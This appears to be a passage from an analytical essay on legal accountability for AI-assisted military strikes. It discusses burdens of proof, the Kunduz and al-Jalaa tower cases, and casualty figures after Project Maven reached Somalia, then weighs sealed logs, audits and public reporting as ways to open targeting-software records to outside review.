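| Interstate commission | The state that brings the claim | "Clear and convincing" evidence before the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission | May count against a state that could have explained |
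| European Court of Human Rights | The applicant, but the state must explain what only it can know | Beyond reasonable doubt, which strong inferences can satisfy | Can contribute to a finding against the state |
| Public debate | Nobody formally | None | Suspicion, and no way to settle the dispute |

In a criminal trial for attacking a civilian object, the prosecutor has to disprove at least one of the five propositions about the target and prove what the accused knew or intended. Function is the easiest to disprove, since neighbours can testify that the workshop repaired only tractors, and benefit is the hardest because it depends on the attacker's plans. The Rome Statute forbids shifting the burden of proof to the accused, so an expectation statement with "unknown" under military advantage would not be enough to convict, although it might support other evidence of recklessness.

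The burden can be easier to meet in claims between states. In June 1998, Eritrean aircraft dropped cluster bombs near a school in the Ethiopian town of Mekele. The claims commission was not convinced that Eritrea had aimed at civilians, but it held Eritrea liable for failing to take all feasible precautions, which did not require identifying a guilty officer. In the 2003 *Oil Platforms* case, the International Court of Justice required the United States to justify its attacks on Iranian platforms in the Gulf as self-defence, and found its evidence of military activity on the platforms insufficient. The decision concerned the right to use force at all, so it doesn't establish that an attacker must always prove that its target was a military objective.

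The European Court of Human Rights goes furthest in demanding explanations. When the authorities hold most of the relevant facts, it can draw inferences from their failure to explain. It also treats an inadequate investigation as a violation in itself, even if nobody can establish whether the killing was unlawful. Its jurisdiction in war is less settled. The court declined to examine the active phase of the 2008 war between Georgia and Russia, but in July 2025 it accepted jurisdiction over Russian attacks across Ukraine. The United States and Israel are outside its system.

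Armed forces apply their own standards of evidence when they respond publicly to reports of civilian harm. Africa Command, which runs US operations in most of Africa, accepts such a report only if the evidence shows it is more likely than not to be true. According to UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link civilian deaths near Jamaame to US strikes*, which relays Al Jazeera, the command used this standard to reject reports that strikes in southern Somalia in November 2025 had killed 10 to 12 civilians. It did not disclose whether it had interviewed any witnesses. The rejection may be correct. The command confirmed strikes on 14 and 15 November, while a UN-led network recorded 12 deaths from 16 to 18 November, during ground fighting as well as air strikes.

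A report judged "not established" may still be true, and the number of true reports rejected this way is likely to grow as cases accumulate. If a command examines 20 reports and considers each 40 per cent likely to be true, it will accept none of them, although about eight are probably true.

### The Kunduz tankers

Germany disclosed a good deal about a disputed airstrike near Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, though much of it came out under pressure. On the night of 3 September 2009, Taliban fighters hijacked two fuel tankers, which became stuck on a sandbank in the river. Colonel Georg Klein, who commanded the German base nearby, asked American pilots to bomb the tankers. An informant had repeatedly assured his staff by telephone that only insurgents were there. The pilots offered to fly low over the site first to scatter the people, but Klein declined. Many of the dead were villagers who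 had come to collect fuel. Germany later made payments for 91 dead and 11 seriously injured people without accepting legal liability.

The German prosecutors faced the same questions about expected advantage, although no AI system was involved. They found that Klein had wanted to keep the fuel from the Taliban and to kill fighters, including a regional commander. Both are specific military gains. They closed the case in April 2010, after about a month, because they accepted that Klein had been convinced no civilians were present.

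Abdul Hanan, who lost two sons aged 12 and eight, took Germany to the European Court of Human Rights. He complained only about the investigation, so the court did not rule on whether the attack was lawful. In February 2021 its Grand Chamber found unanimously that Germany had not violated its duty to investigate. The court gave weight to evidence that nobody could have altered afterwards, above all recordings of the radio traffic with the pilots and the aircraft's infrared images. These records supported Klein's account of what he had believed. It also noted that a parliamentary inquiry had given the case a high level of public scrutiny.

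The defence ministry at first kept a military police report from the public. After the newspaper *Bild* revealed it in November 2009, the armed forces' chief of staff and a senior official lost their posts, and Franz Josef Jung, defence minister at the time of the attack, resigned from the cabinet. NATO's investigation report stayed classified, but prosecutors released an edited version of their reasons. The case ended with a fairly full public account of what the commander believed. There was still no agreed number of dead, partly because German soldiers reached the riverbank only around midday, after local people had removed most of the bodies.

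When an attack begins with a software recommendation, the log of what appeared on the officer's screen is the equivalent of the radio recording. Without the log, a prosecutor would have to accept or reject the officer's word about what the system recommended.

### The al-Jalaa tower

Israel disclosed much less about the al-Jalaa tower in Gaza City, which its aircraft destroyed on 15 May 2021. The building contained flats and the offices of the Associated Press and Al Jazeera. The army telephoned a warning about an hour before the strike, and nobody died. The army said Hamas military intelligence had equipment in the building. The Associated Press replied that it had seen no sign of Hamas in its 15 years there.

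Antony Blinken, then the American secretary of state, said two days later that he had seen no evidence. He then said that Israel had supplied information through intelligence channels, which he would not discuss. In June Gilad Erdan, Israel's ambassador in Washington, told the Associated Press that Israel struck because Hamas had been developing a system there to jam Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets, but he published no evidence. Human Rights Watch investigated the destruction of four Gaza towers in May and reported in August that it had found no evidence of a current or long-term presence of armed groups in any of them.

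If true, Erdan's claim would support a real military advantage, because a working jammer would have let more rockets through. But it does not establish how much the strike would impair the project or benefit Israel. An hour's warning is long enough to carry out laptops and small components, though perhaps not heavy equipment, and the project might have been days or years from use. Israel published neither the date of its last observation nor an estimate of the delay it expected the strike to cause.

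The army may have had good reasons to protect an informant or an intercepted line, but it could still have revealed how many independent sources it had and how recent they were. Israeli officers later described the 2021 campaign as the first "AI war", but nobody has established whether software helped choose this tower. In November 2021 Nitzan Alon, a reserve general who had led a review for the army, called the strike a mistake because the diplomatic damage had outweighed the operational gain. That is a judgement about policy, and it doesn't settle whether the building was a military objective.

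### American strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

For a whole campaign, the available evidence is mostly counts of strikes and deaths. On 18 November 2026, the monitoring group Airwars and The Intercept jointly published the journalist Namir Shabibi's analysis of American strikes in Somalia, which appeared in The Intercept as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). Project Maven's image-recognition models reached Baledogle Airbase in Somalia in December 2017, according to Katrina Manson's book on the project. Shabibi compared Airwars' records of alleged American strikes from the two years before that date with those from the two years after. The counts below come from Bot Mutiny's summary of the investigation, *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), and the deaths per strike are calculated from them.

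| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so 35 of the 54 additional deaths reflect more strikes and 19 reflect more deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians may have risen by chance. If 9 of the first 64 strikes and 32 of the next 153 harmed civilians, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in four even if the underlying risk had stayed the same.

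Other changes came at nearly the same time. In 2017 President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The administration loosened the "near certainty" rule there, which had also covered harm to civilians, and let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes. The military also increased its use of private contractors. Oladipo (2026), in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*, likewise attributes part of the first Trump administration's record number of strikes to the looser rules.

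The timing somewhat supports this explanation. Amnesty International counted 34 strikes in 2017 after the designation and 47 in 2018, according to figures SpaceWar published in 2019. Strikes had surged from April 2017, so both periods average nearly four a month. By that count, strikes did not accelerate in Maven's first year. The pace jumped at the start of 2019, with 24 strikes in two months. Amnesty's numbers are not directly comparable with Airwars', and software can take a year to become useful, so the timing does not rule out a role for Maven.

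Shabibi notes that the number of strikes Maven assisted is still classified. He concedes that other factors contributed and that without such information it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in a large enough sample of cases. The figures support his narrower finding that there is no evidence of reduced harm. However, harm might have risen further without Maven, and the public data cannot rule that out.

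The official replies don't address the comparison. Bot Mutiny quotes a Palantir spokesperson who called Maven's technology critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", and includes no Pentagon response. Africa Command had earlier said that strikes and raids in Somalia over more than a decade had caused two civilian casualties, a woman and a child killed in April 2018. The Intercept (2020) obtained internal documents in which the command tracked seven reports of attacks that allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians in the first half of 2019. The command has since revised some of its findings. By early 2026 it had paused giving casualty estimates to reporters, according to Oladipo.

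Even undisputed casualty totals could not show whether each target offered a military advantage. In Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia*, Nour Kelzi of the Legal Agenda, a research organisation, says of a wider data set that the figures alone do not prove illegality, but could point to it when considered with the intelligence, the weapons and the precautions. For Somalia, the Pentagon could answer much of the question by marking each of the 153 strikes as assisted by Maven or not, and comparing the two groups under the same rules. That method may not work for newer wars. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, reports that Maven supported almost all of about 13,500 American strikes in Iran, which leaves hardly any unassisted strikes for comparison.

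### Who could see the AI records

A 2019 strike illustrates how little an injured person can find out. During the raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A man named Barakat lost an arm, and two of his friends were killed. He told NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven's role became public only in 2026, through Manson's book, so until then outsiders could not have asked what the software had detected or what the commander inferred from it.

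Human Rights Watch attributes this opacity partly to official secrecy, trade secrets and missing documentation. It calls for transparency about AI's role in the use of force, for auditing and review after attacks, and for a way for victims to obtain a remedy. Outsiders could get access to the records in several ways, which differ in who sees which information.

| Proposal | What it would reveal | To whom | Likely opponents |
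|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed logs | At first, only that a record exists and is unchanged | A court or inquiry that later opens it | Commanders and vendors who fear liability |
| Security-cleared auditors | Individual files, review times and patterns of error | The auditors, and the public in outline | Intelligence agencies, allies who shared secrets, vendors |
| Published summaries | Totals, such as strikes, deaths and rejected nominations | Everyone | Armed forces that fear embarrassment or helping the enemy |
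| Legislators' requests | Whatever the government hands over | Members of parliament, sometimes in secret | Governments and their majorities |

A sealed log requires little trust in the force that keeps it. The force sends a short digital fingerprint of the record to an outside body every day, and any later change to the record would produce a different fingerprint. The fingerprint cannot show whether the record was true or complete when it was made, so the log also has to include rejected nominations and failed runs. Such a log would give investigators something like the radio recordings from Kunduz. Secrecy is a poor objection because the outside body holds only a string of characters.

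Auditors could compare hundreds of cases and find a run of failed expectations that no single investigation would reveal. Hudson argues for a mandatory pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. The pause is the most contentious part, since a commander would lose a central tool in the middle of a war, and the enemy could try to trigger it with false reports. The audit and the accounting could go ahead without a pause. The auditor's independence matters, though. The Pentagon already has an inspector general with access to classified files, but President Trump dismissed the one then in office, along with more than a dozen at other agencies, in January 2025.

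Limited public summaries already exist. Congress requires the Pentagon to report on civilian harm, and Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) describes a report in which the department accepted that toll for two attacks in Yemen in 2025. The report leaked to the press before it was available online. Such a report can establish that people died, which is important to their families. To help judge military advantage, it would also need to include the number of targets that software nominated, the share that reviewers rejected, and the share of expected advantages that later assessments confirmed. Annual totals of that kind would help an enemy very little.

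How much legislators can learn depends on who has the power to compel answers. In Germany, a quarter of the members of the Bundestag's defence committee can require it to hold an inquiry, so the opposition can force one. In the United States Congress, the majority generally controls subpoenas, and members who see classified files usually cannot publish them. Even when a request succeeds, the department under examination may choose which documents to hand over, so legislators would benefit from a sealed log to check them against.

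A new weapons treaty would probably not create any of these rights. In November 2026, states at a United Nations conference were deciding whether to open negotiations on autonomous weapons, but the UN definition excludes systems such as Maven that only identify targets. For now, a duty to keep and disclose those systems' records would have to come from national law or the contract with the supplier.
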